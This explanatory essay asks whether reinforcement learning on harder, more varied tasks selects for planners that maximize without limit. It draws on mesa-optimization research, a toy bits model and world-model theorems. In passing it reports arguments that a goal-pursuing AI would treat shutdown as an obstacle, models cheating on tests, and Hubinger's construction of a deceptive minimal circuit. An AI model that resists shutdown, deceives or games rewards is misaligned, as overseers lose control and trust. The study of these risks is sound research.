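# Whether Training for Higher Reward Selects for Maximizing Planners

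## What the claim says, and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system through repeated attempts at a task. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and a training program adjusts the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more frequent. For years, its best-known products were programs that played board and video games. More recently, developers have used it to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

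Some AI safety researchers claim that as developers do more training for higher reward, on harder and more varied tasks, it favours systems that work out where their possible actions would lead, choose among them by outcome, and push that outcome as far as it can go. Other researchers expect trained systems to remain large collections of limited rules, each fitted to some part of the training tasks, with planning as at most one tool among them.

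The difference matters most in situations that training did not cover. Rules fitted to old situations will often fail in unfamiliar ones, whereas a system that plans can work out a new course of action. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) warned in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that such a system might take extreme actions well outside its intended behaviour, even if its programmers never meant to build a planner.

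### How reinforcement learning changes a policy

A policy is the learned mapping from what a system observes to what it does. In current systems, the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It outputs a probability for each available action.

1. The system makes a number of attempts, drawing each action at random according to the policy's probabilities, so that two attempts at the same task can differ.
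2. The scoring rule assigns each attempt its reward.
3. The training program subtracts from each reward the average that the current policy earns, or an estimate of that average. The difference is the attempt's *advantage*.
4. The program shifts the weights slightly. Actions from attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, actions from attempts with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage.
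5. The next round starts from the changed policy.

In symbols, let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*, let R be the reward and b the average. The change in the weights due to one action is proportional to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(a|s)

where ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more probable. A positive advantage moves the weights along that direction and a negative one moves them back.

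Suppose a language model makes eight attempts at an algebra problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Every step in a right attempt becomes a little more likely, even if it was useless or mistaken, because the simplest versions of the method spread the credit over the whole attempt. Over many problems, the useless steps appear about as often in failures as in successes, so the changes to their likelihood roughly cancel.

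The strength of the push depends on how often the policy already succeeds. If a policy chooses the rewarded action with probability p and an unrewarded one otherwise, its average reward is p and the expected push on the log-odds of the rewarded action is p(1 − p). The push is 0.25 when p is 0.5, and about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Learning is therefore slow when success is rare or nearly certain, and a behaviour the policy never tries gets no push.

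In this loop, the training program uses the reward to change the policy's weights, but doesn't give the policy the reward as a goal. After thousands of such changes, the network may or may not contain anything that represents reward. The reward also depends only on behaviour, so a network that works out the winning move earns the same as one that happens to have the right rule for that position. If training does favour planners, then either planners do better somewhere in the tasks, or something about the way weights change makes planners easier to reach.

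*Optimization pressure* is the tendency of training to change a policy in whatever direction raises its reward. Hubinger and colleagues measure in bits how much it narrows the set of candidate policies, with each bit halving the set. Narrowing a million policies to one takes about twenty bits.

### Language models start from imitation

Developers *pretrain* a language model before they apply reinforcement learning. The network processes an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people, and at each point assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Every token supplies a correction, so nobody has to score the network's output. The pretrained network continues a text much as a person would, so the policy it starts reinforcement learning with is largely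 an imitation of people.

Developers call everything after this stage post-training. A primer from PyTorch, the open-source machine-learning project, describes it as the way to teach models to reason and to answer in a way people like. A lecture in the RLHF Book, *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, gives the usual order: pretraining, fine-tuning on instructions with example answers, reinforcement learning on human judgments of quality, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In that last stage, the model writes a long chain of reasoning and a final answer. A program compares the answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and the reward is typically 1 or 0. The lecture repeats an image that the computer scientist Yann LeCun used in 2016, in which pretraining is the cake, fine-tuning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. It adds that, for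 models that act as agents, reinforcement learning may now use too much computing to be called the cherry.

In the loop above, each token is an action, and the situation is the whole text so far. *RL in Name Only?* argues that this set-up is a degenerate case that hardly needs the framework of reinforcement learning, because the situation consists only of the model's own past actions. The criticism seems weaker for a model that uses tools, since the text then also contains replies from the outside world.

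How much the later stages add is a matter of dispute. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, holds that language models owe their abilities mainly to pretraining. In the discussion under his post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* he offered a piece of arithmetic. Imagine a problem that takes twenty correct steps in a row, and a pretrained model with a 10 percent chance of getting each step right. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.1 to the twentieth power, which is never, for practical purposes. If reinforcement learning raises the figure for each step to 95 percent, the chance of success becomes about 36 percent. From outside that looks like a new ability, although the model could already take every one of the steps. (It also follows from the loop that the model could not have learned this on the twenty-step problem itself, where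 it would practically never have earned a reward. It would have needed shorter problems first.)

A reader objected there that the amount of information is the wrong measure. Most of what a model learns is facts about the world, whereas its goals and general ways of reasoning may take up very little room, and reinforcement learning may work on exactly those. Byrnes accepted most of this but pointed out that pretraining supplies goal-like behaviour too. A pretrained model will readily continue a remark about being cold with one about putting on a coat, and once the model can operate tools, that continuation becomes an action. A language model that plans may have learned the habit from text in which people describe their plans, so a claim about reward needs evidence that training on reward added something to it.

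### Heuristics, planners and maximizers

A *heuristic* is a learned rule that maps features of the present situation to an action without working out the consequences of alternatives. Such rules can work very well. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of tic-tac-toe, which can be played perfectly with a short list of simple rules, starting with completing a line if possible and blocking the opponent's line if necessary. In a neural network, a heuristic is a pattern of weights, not a rule written in words. In the comments under *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, a 2022 essay by the researcher Thane Ruthenis, one critic imagined a network in which a circle detector, when active, raises the probability of moving right. A network can collect its reward by following rules like this one without representing reward internally.

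A *planner* forms possible courses of action, predicts their consequences and uses those predictions to choose what to do. A clear example is a conventional chess program with tree search. It lists the legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, down to some depth. It scores the position at the end of each line, works back up the tree assuming that each side picks its best option, and plays the move with the highest score. The scores come from a heuristic, such as a count of the pieces, so a planner can contain heuristics. A heuristic can also control a planner, as when a rule such as "in an unfamiliar place, stop and think" switches a planning routine on and off.

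A bottle cap, another example from Hubinger and colleagues, keeps water in a bottle without selecting anything, though an onlooker could describe it as if that were its goal. A human designer searched for a shape that would hold water before the cap existed. A thermostat does a little more, since it compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heater accordingly, but it only applies this one rule repeatedly, without predicting anything. If someone opens a window, an ordinary thermostat will run the heater for longer, but it won't act to get the window closed.

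Some game-playing agents store an estimate of the total reward that will follow each action in each kind of situation, and take the action with the highest estimate. These agents rely on heuristics, although their estimates reflect consequences and some researchers speak of an implicit plan. The agent learned about those consequences during training. When choosing, it only looks up the estimates and compares them, and it cannot work out a new estimate for a blocked road it has never encountered.

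Another example is a chess network that takes in a position and outputs a move in a single pass, with no search program around it. This description leaves open how the network chooses its moves. Its weights may hold many thousands of heuristics for different patterns of pieces, its successive layers may carry out some form of looking ahead, or both may be true. Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that an ordinary network able to play chess well would plausibly have had to learn something like tree search internally. Testing this requires evidence about the inside of the network, in addition to its strong play.

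A *maximizer* is a planner that keeps looking for and taking ways to get more of what it aims at, with no level at which it stops. A planner with a *capped aim* can fully meet that aim at some level, after which more effort brings it nothing it pursues. For example, two warehouse robots might both plan their routes but value the results differently. The first values an outcome with n boxes on the shelf at n, and the second values it at n or 10, whichever is smaller. The robots may behave identically up to the tenth box, and they cannot be distinguished by a test with only ten boxes in the room. If there are more boxes next door, the first robot goes to fetch them, but the second has no reason to.

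The word "maximize" can be confusing here because it has two uses. A planner maximizes in a thin sense when it picks the highest-scoring option on its list, as the second robot does and as the chess program does at every move. But a system is a maximizer only if its search for more is open-ended. If the chess program counts all wins alike, its aim within the game has a ceiling, because once it has found a forced win, a more crushing win is worth nothing extra.

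### Telling a planner by its structure or by its behaviour

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They call a network of this kind a *mesa-optimizer* when training produces it. They gloss the Greek "mesa" as "below", because the network sits one level beneath the training program, which is also an optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's objective is whatever training happened to produce, not one the programmers specified. A planner need not meet this full definition. A system that forms two or three courses of action, predicts how each would turn out and drops the bad ones is a planner even if nobody can find a separate, explicit objective in its weights.

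The paper also describes an alternative based only on behaviour. A system's *behavioral objective* is the objective that an observer with perfect methods would infer from everything the system does. The weakness of this definition is that it gives everything an objective, even a brick, whose behaviour perfectly fits the objective of doing what bricks do. The structural definition is hard to apply. The paper says that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists and that researchers have only a limited ability to see inside neural networks. A footnote adds that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective, which is a large concession for a framework built on search.

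A better behavioural test is to block the system's usual route to an outcome. If it reliably finds another route to the same outcome, it is natural to say that it pursues that outcome. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay on arguments for catastrophe from AI, similarly defines goal-directedness by internal coherence and flexible behaviour, and treats planning from consequences as a separate concept. It is right to separate them, because a system can reroute without planning. Someone who keeps one hand on the wall of a maze will get round new obstacles and escape from many different mazes without predicting anything. The rule fails only in special cases, such as when the goal is in the middle of the maze, beside walls that do not connect with the outer wall, and the follower circles for ever. Rerouting is therefore evidence of planning to the extent that no simple rule would handle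 the kinds of obstacles used, and designing such obstacles takes some ingenuity.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to generalize to a range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The conference version, *General agents need world models*, states the condition more exactly. In an environment that the agent can observe completely, its performance must stay within a fixed distance of the best possible (a "regret bound") on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals. The result derives one ingredient of planning, the ability to predict, from competent behaviour. It does not establish that the agent also uses its predictions to compare courses of action when it acts. The agent might do so, or it might have absorbed the same information as a great many ready-made responses.

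### The claim in five steps

With these terms the claim breaks up into five statements, each of which could be false while the ones before it are true.

1. As training tasks become harder and more varied, a policy needs more optimization for each task it meets if it is to go on earning high reward.
2. Planning at the moment of action supplies that optimization more cheaply than heuristics stored in advance.
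3. Training can reach planners. A series of small changes to the weights, each of which improves reward, leads from the present network to one that plans.
4. A planner that training finds in this way is a maximizer, with no cap on its aim.
5. The pressure lasts long enough. Reward goes on separating better policies from worse ones until the maximizer has appeared.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about tasks and the resources they require. The best-known argument for them is a small model by Hubinger and colleagues, which compares searching at the moment of action with tuning beforehand. Step 3 is about the path training takes. Training may miss an excellent design if a half-built version of it earns no reward. Many people take for granted that the path leads to planning. *Social agency*, an essay critical of this assumption, describes a common picture in which reflexes generalize to heuristics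 and heuristics to a general planning algorithm. The essay questions whether even humans develop this way, and describes planning as a set of separate behaviours that people learn from one another.

Authors skip step 4 most often. In *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, for example, Ruthenis argues that a system able to cope with any new domain must contain an inner optimization loop, that this loop must maximize some metric, and that the system is therefore a utility-maximizer. That is correct in the thin sense of "maximize". But the second warehouse robot also has an inner loop and a metric, and it stops at ten boxes. Showing that a system that plans will also always seek more requires a further argument about what sort of metric training would leave inside a planner, and that argument belongs in step 4.

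The steps form a chain, so moderate doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 33 percent. These figures are only illustrative, and a low probability for the chain would not mean that maximizers are unlikely, because developers can also build planning in by hand, as they did for chess and Go. In that case, steps 2 and 3 hardly matter.

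The five steps don't specify what a maximizer would aim at. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Training cannot distinguish an agent that heads for doors from one that heads for red things, because they would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors. Either agent could be a planner, and could also be a maximizer. In the exchange under *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, Ruthenis's critics insisted on distinguishing the structure of a system's motivation from its target. He agreed that training would probably miss the exact target, but maintained that it pushes towards the maximizing structure.

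The best-known defenders of the claim, or of something close to it, are Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Byrnes and Ruthenis, though their positions differ somewhat. Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to the essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a core worry in arguments like the book's is that training gives a system a messy set of strange drives, which become catastrophic once the system is powerful enough. Byrnes restated his position in 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), and limits it to systems that choose their actions by reinforcement learning or search. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he mostly exempts current language models because he sees them as imitators, and he grants that real systems will optimize imperfectly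 and may have a mixture of goals. Ruthenis's 2022 essay is still the most direct defence of step 4, though he has since moved on to researching models of the world that are separate from any agent.

Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose take the opposing view. Turner argued in 2022 that trained systems generally do not pursue reward, and he has since denied that language models' cheating on tests in 2025 shows otherwise.

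## Why varied and difficult tasks may favour planning

Steps 1 and 2 of the claim are that harder and more varied tasks require more optimization, and that planning provides it more efficiently than stored heuristics. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues supported both steps with a calculation short enough to check by hand. Its result for the variety of tasks is quite different from its result for the amount of training.

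### How much optimization a task needs

If one policy in a thousand is good enough for some task, selecting the good ones takes about ten bits of optimization. If only one in a billion is good enough, it takes about thirty. Long tasks take many bits because the bits for successive steps add up. For example, a task with thirty steps, where one action in four is right at each step, takes sixty bits. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that every level of performance requires a minimum number of bits, whatever process supplies them.

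This is hard to dispute, but the number of bits needed depends on where training starts. A pretrained language model that already solves a problem once in eight attempts needs only about three more bits to solve it reliably, even if a network with random weights would almost never solve it. Step 1 is therefore most likely to hold for tasks that pretraining hasn't already made easy. A task that people find hard can also require few bits, if a short rule that nobody has noticed solves it.

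### Dividing the work between training and search

The bits can come from two places. The training program can tune the network's responses in advance, or the network can search at run time, meaning each time it faces a task. Doing *x* bits of search amounts to picking the best of 2ˣ candidates, so ten bits correspond to about a thousand. Hubinger and colleagues' model has four quantities:

- *P* is the total optimization, in bits, that training supplies. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, provided that each reward carries about the same number of bits.
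- *N* is the number of task instances, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- *x* is the number of bits of optimization that the network does by searching at run time.
- *f(x)* is the number of training bits it takes to build a network capable of *x* bits of search.

After the cost of search, training has *P* − *f(x)* bits left for tuning heuristics. No heuristic helps with more than one instance, so these bits have to be split *N* ways. The search ability, by contrast, needs building only once, and the network can apply all *x* bits of it to whichever instance it meets. The optimization that each instance receives is therefore

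*T(x)* = (*P* − *f(x)*)/*N* + *x*

and the best *x* is the one that makes *T* largest without *f(x)* exceeding *P*.

Suppose that *P* is 100,000 and *f(x)* = 10*x*², so each further bit of search adds more to *f(x)* than the one before.

| Instances (*N*) | Best *x* | Cost of search, *f(x)* | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 9,999.75 | 10,000.25 | 10,000 |
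| 1,000 | 50 | 25,000 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten instances, training can tune each one so thoroughly that search adds only a quarter of a bit to the ten thousand bits from tuning. With a thousand instances, building the search ability takes 25 bits of tuning away from each instance, but search then adds 50. With ten thousand instances, tuning alone would provide only ten bits each, and the best option is to put the whole budget into search.

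The best *x* comes from weighing one small increase in search. Each extra bit adds one bit to every instance and takes away *f′(x)*/*N* bits of tuning, where *f′(x)* is the cost of the next bit of search. The increase is worthwhile until the two are equal:

d*T*/d*x* = 1 − *f′(x)*/*N* = 0, so *f′(x)* = *N*

In the example, *f′(x)* is 20*x*, so the best *x* is *N*/20. For *N* = 10,000 that would be 500 bits of search, but *f*(500) is 2.5 million, and the budget runs out at *x* = 100.

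### More variety or more training

In this model, variety determines the best amount of search, because the condition *f′(x)* = *N* does not include *P*. If developers train ten times as long on the same thousand instances, the best *x* stays at 50 while the tuning per instance rises from 75 bits to 975. Search then provides about 5 percent of the total, down from 40 percent. More training increases search only where the budget had run out, as with the ten thousand instances, and only until *x* reaches 500.

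"Scaling up" reinforcement learning can mean increasing the training alone or increasing the number of instances as well. Starting from the middle row of the table, quadrupling both makes the best *x* 200 and puts the whole budget into search. Quadrupling the training alone produces a network with better heuristics. Anyone who predicts that larger training runs will produce planners therefore has to specify that the number of tasks will grow too.

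Small experiments on transformers, the type of network behind language models, show a similar pattern. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to predict the next output of a hidden mathematical rule from a few examples. When the training data contained up to about 64 rules, the network behaved as though no others existed, and it failed on new ones. With more rules and the same total amount of training, it could handle rules that were not in its training data.

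Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that variety had the same effect in three kinds of prediction task, and that longer training had the opposite effect. At intermediate levels of variety, their networks first came close to the general solution, then drifted toward the memorized one. The time before this drift grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that above some critical variety, about 7,000 tasks in its set-up, the memorized solution never replaces the general one.

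These results fit the model's distinction between variety and training better than they fit its mechanism. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, concluded that the parts of a small transformer that memorize and the parts that generalize develop largely independently, which looks more like a race between them than the division of a fixed budget. The experiments also used prediction, without any reward, and the general solution was a statistical procedure such as fitting a line to the examples. The results support the idea that variety favours general procedures over memorized answers, but a general procedure need not be a search.

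### What happens when the assumptions fail

Hubinger and colleagues call their model a toy model with many questionable simplifications. The most important is the assumption that task instances share nothing, because real tasks share a great deal. For example, a habit of reading the error message first helps a programmer with thousands of different faults.

To see the effect, let *t* be the fraction of each bit of tuning that carries over to every other instance. An effective number of instances, *M*, then takes the place of *N*:

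*M* = *N* / (1 + *t*(*N* − 1))

If *t* is 1 percent, a thousand instances count as about 91, ten thousand count as about 99, and no number of them counts as more than 100. For the thousand instances, the best *x* drops from 50 to below 5, and search adds little more than two bits to a total of about 1,100. Such even transfer is unrealistic too, since a good rule for repairing software may be useless in a negotiation. But the model's conclusion is fragile if so little transfer can limit the pull toward search. Experiments are needed to measure how much patterns of reasoning carry over between environments.

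The model also assumes that a search algorithm takes the same number of bits to build whatever the tasks are. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks alike everywhere, though they grant that the number won't be completely independent of the tasks, which seems a large concession. A program that searches through chess moves needs the rules of chess and a way to recognize a good position. Suppose that acquiring such knowledge takes 30 bits for each instance. With a thousand instances, search then yields 95 bits each, slightly worse than the 100 from heuristics alone. With ten thousand, the knowledge takes three times the entire budget. If the instances really had nothing in common, planning could exceed the budget in the very cases where the model favours it most.

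A network can avoid much of this burden by reading the rules of a new task from the situation in front of it, as a person does with a manual. That again requires the tasks to have something in common, if only the language of the manual. Shared structure can therefore favour heuristics, if rules of action carry over between tasks, or planning, if knowledge of consequences does. Step 2 is most plausible for tasks like Go, chess and shogi, Hubinger and colleagues' own examples, where actions have the same effects throughout but there are so many possible positions that they rarely repeat.

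Search may also need some training before it is usable. If that takes 50,000 bits on top of the 10*x*², heuristics alone remain the better choice up to about 1,400 instances.

Computation at run time is also limited. Fifty bits of search by brute force would require checking about a million billion candidates. If the network can only check a million, which is 20 bits, the best total for a thousand instances is 116 bits, and 96 of those come from heuristics. Heuristics can extend the search by discarding whole classes of bad candidates at once, so a mixture is a more natural result than a pure planner. In 2019, when developers used vastly more computation to train a typical network than to run it, Hubinger and colleagues expected most networks to consist of highly tuned heuristics. They also expected that a network able to store intermediate results would find it easier to search. A language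 model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can store intermediate results in that text.

Tasks that involve predicting people may also favour planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that, because people plan, a network trained to predict them may need some way to reason about plans, which it could then reuse to choose its own actions. To guard against unwanted planners, they mention training many specialized systems on restricted tasks instead of one general system.

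### The comparison with evolution

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their model with plants and animals. Natural selection acts on organisms across a very wide range of situations, so the behaviour it tunes directly, as in plants, has to be very simple. Animals with nervous systems can work out some of their behaviour from what is happening around them. Humans do this well enough to cope with environments their ancestors never faced.

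The comparison with evolution shows that a process which selects only on results can produce planners. It is poor evidence about how often this happens, since plants live in the same varied world and survive without search. Evolution also selects DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, and this puts pressure on the brain's design to be compact. Training sets a network's weights directly and, as Hubinger and colleagues note, lacks this bottleneck, so one of the pressures that may have favoured planning in animals is missing. They call the comparison an evocative analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

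A common reply is that evolved creatures carry out adaptations and do not maximize their fitness. People want food, warmth and admiration because wanting these things helped their ancestors leave descendants. When contraception became available, people used it, although having fewer children is a poor way to spread one's genes. This is a good objection to the idea that a system selected for high reward will aim at reward. It is a much weaker objection to step 2, because a couple who use contraception are planning well, though for a different end from the one evolution selected for. Still, human planning operates alongside hunger, fear and habit, which often decide what a person plans for or whether they plan at all. If evolution is the guide, we should expect a planner that also relies on many heuristics.

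### Soares on long tasks

The bits model assumes that the policy sees each task instance in full at the start, but in a long task new situations also arise along the way. In a novel large-scale engineering project, for example, obstacles keep disrupting the initial plan. Soares (2023) argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that a system that switches to a new target at every obstacle will not finish such work, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same outcome.

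Soares calls this behaviour wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. In an illustration he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares thinks it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for a system to succeed at long and difficult tasks without behaving this way. He adds that the outcome the system steers toward need not be the one its developers trained it on, and gives contraception as an example.

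Soares's argument is a strong one against storing a complete plan in advance. If ten different setbacks can occur at each of twenty stages, there are 10²⁰ possible histories, far too many for training to prepare a response to each. But if the right response depends only on the stage and the present setback, two hundred rules are enough. A system that followed them would keep returning to its course, as an autopilot does, without planning anything. Planning becomes worthwhile when setbacks interact, as they do in many large projects, where the best response to a late delivery may depend on how much money is left and who fell ill last month. Even so, the argument supports persistent steering more directly than planning.

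Critics commenting on the post objected to the word "wanting". A system may be very good at working out which action would produce the most of some outcome X, and just as good at doing this for Y if someone asks about Y instead. A simple program that repeatedly requests the next step toward X from this system will get past obstacles to X, and anyone can redirect the arrangement by changing the request. By Soares's definition, this arrangement wants X. The critics argued that the case for danger depends on aims that people cannot control, and that the definition covers systems without such aims. They also thought that language models' growing success at longer tasks, with little sign of aims of their own, should already count as evidence against his view.

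His defenders replied that the world is too complicated for a system that only gives advice. A full plan for a series of experiments would need a branch for every possible result and any new theory it might suggest, so something has to keep reasoning as the results come in. The critics could accept this and ask their question again after every result. One of them imagined a six-month project in which a human reviewer rates each hour of the system's work by how well it seems to serve the final objective. A system trained this way might aim only to satisfy the reviewer, even though the project as a whole was directed at a distant outcome. Companies are a rough parallel, because they can carry out long-term plans through employees who mainly want to please their managers.

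The critics seem right that competence at long tasks does not require every component to have a fixed long-term aim. But a component that can work out good steps toward any X is still a planner, so their reply does not refute step 2. The reply matters more for step 4, because a planner that takes its aim from each request has no standing aim to maximize. A planner may also deal with only some kinds of obstacles. A chess program can respond to every legal move, but it does nothing if someone tips over the board, because its search covers only the game.

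Soares warns that a system that overcomes obstacles in general would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. A reviewer of his post replied that the system might also be motivated to act with integrity, and that this motivation could prevail when it conflicts with overcoming an obstacle.

Data on the link itself are scarce. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports preliminary results from simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability in AI agents. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Soares would expect this correlation, but it would also appear if some models were simply better than others at most tasks.

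### Competent agents contain a world model

If a competent policy has to learn to predict the results of its actions anyway, then planning adds only a procedure for comparing the predictions, and *f(x)* is smaller than it would otherwise be. The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns these predictions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" can refer to many things, including video generators and learned simulators. In the theorem, it means an estimate, with limited error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

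The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent observes the full state and doesn't act at random. Each of its goals is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and a goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. On every goal of depth up to *d*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its permitted failure rate.

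The proof uses the agent's choices as measurements. Imagine a button that opens a door with an unknown probability *p*. The agent's goal offers two alternatives. It can start by stepping left, and then succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times in the next hundred presses. Or it can start by stepping right, and then succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. A competent agent takes the likelier alternative. With *k* at zero it steps right, and as *k* goes up there comes a point where it switches to the left. If the switch comes at around 30, then *p* is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model, with an error for each estimate *p̂* of at most

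|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*d* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *p* = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10 percent, the error is at most about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover any such information from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state. They tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and obtained models that were accurate on average even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

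Two papers relax the conditions. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average, and allows agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. He stresses that an agent's goals determine what it has to represent, and that no theorem can show that it must draw distinctions that none of its goals test. For step 1, this means that adding tasks requires a richer model only if the new tasks depend on new facts about the world. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also extends the result to randomness and partial observation, and shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough to recover a model from a deterministic agent that observes everything.

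Richens and colleagues caution that the theorem doesn't show that an agent plans with its model, and stored responses would be enough to pass the test. The number of goals the proof needs grows with the depth, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. For the experiment's environment at depth 50, this is something like 100,000 goals, and a computer can easily store a first move for each. A world model could be recovered from such a table, roughly as a map could be drawn from a complete set of driving directions, but an agent that only looks up its moves never uses that model. The number of all possible goals, however, grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a network that handled every one would have to compute its responses somehow.

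Cifuentes's proof includes an even plainer example. For the goals he uses under partial observation, an optimal agent makes one considered choice at the start and then moves at random. The goals don't penalize slowness, so the agent eventually makes every required visit this way. It has to know which of two outcomes is more likely, and its choices reveal the environment's probabilities, but it never plans a route.

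## Which solutions neural networks tend to find

Suppose steps 1 and 2 hold, so some planner would earn more reward on the training tasks than any set of heuristics that fits in the same network. Training might still never produce that planner. A network with billions of weights can fit the same training signal in an enormous number of ways, and training has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to reach some of them far more readily than others. Step 3 depends on this bias and on *reachability*, the existence of a path of small improvements that ends at a planner.

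### Short descriptions and fast computation

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument for planners, separate from their bits model, is based on compression. A network whose only task is to output the route through one very long maze could store every turn, or it could store a procedure for solving mazes and run it on the map. If the route passes 10,000 junctions with two choices each, the list of turns takes 10,000 bits. A program that explores outward from the start until it reaches the exit, then traces the route back, might take 3,000. A training method with a strong enough bias towards short descriptions would therefore find the general solver, even though the network only saw one maze.

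The researcher John Wentworth, quoted in the essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), thinks a search with a simple objective is so much more compact than many situation-specific computations that we can probably rule out the latter.

A bias towards fast computation would instead favour stored turns over a maze solver, because reading out a stored turn takes one step, while the solver may have to visit every square in the maze. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics worked out in advance during training. The compression argument works only if real training favours short programs much more than fast ones.

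The 2022 essay argues that training for higher reward does not select for maximizing planners. Human programmers write short programs to save their own time, even if the computer takes longer, and the shortest program is often a very slow search, such as sorting a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. In deep learning, developers fix the number of layers, the arithmetic per layer and the memory beforehand, and training adjusts the weights to perform as well as possible within those limits. Search uses computation that could have run a better policy. The essay also says that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, favours weights of small overall size, which is different from favouring a short program.

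This is a good reply to Wentworth's strong conclusion, but a network with a fixed computation budget isn't penalized for using all of it. If a network has a hundred layers and its best heuristics need forty, it can run a search in the other sixty without taking computation from the heuristics. The essay itself makes an exception for tasks such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit. Wentworth also objected in the comments that general search need not mean listing candidates and scoring them, since people solve hard problems mostly through subproblems and analogies. The essay's author answered that this kind of reasoning, which may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, is "not very search-like". But someone who predicts the results of three plans and picks one is still a planner, and an argument against networks that check thousands of candidates doesn't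 rule out that sort of planning.

### The conjecture about minimal circuits

Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. They based this conjecture, which they called speculative, on the opposition between brevity and speed. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between an input and an output.

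The 2019 conjecture grew out of a question in Paul Christiano's *Open question* (2018), which asked whether the smallest circuit for a problem could be a "daemon", a system that solves the problem only because doing so serves some other goal. A daemon has to work out that it should solve the problem, and a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning. Christiano's question is narrower than the 2019 conjecture, because a planner that simply aims to solve the problem is not a daemon. He also thought the answer had little intrinsic importance, because almost all realistic training has a strong bias towards simplicity.

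Later that year, Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, gave a conditional counterexample to Christiano's version. It has three steps.

1. Assume a set of tasks for which the smallest adequate circuit does some machine learning of its own. It searches for a good model of the data in front of it, then runs that model.
2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks the model it finds behaves deceptively.
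3. Merge the tasks into a single task that begins by drawing one of them at random. A circuit does well enough on the merged task exactly when it does well enough on average over the set. The smallest circuit is therefore the same one as before, and it is deceptive.

A commenter noticed that the proof uses neither a property of deception nor the assumption that the circuit searches, so it would work equally well for any other property. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, and explained that he included the part about search to make the assumptions plausible. Whether minimal circuits search therefore depends on whether such a set of tasks exists.

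Hubinger thinks so because a table of answers grows with every problem added, while a learning procedure stays the same size, so with enough problems the table must lose. His critic replied that people search because they don't know the answer, but the best possible circuit can have the answer, or an excellent heuristic, built in. Hubinger then gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to see what would beat moving downhill. The critic conceded that a table would fail there but still expected direct heuristics to do better on reasonably structured problems.

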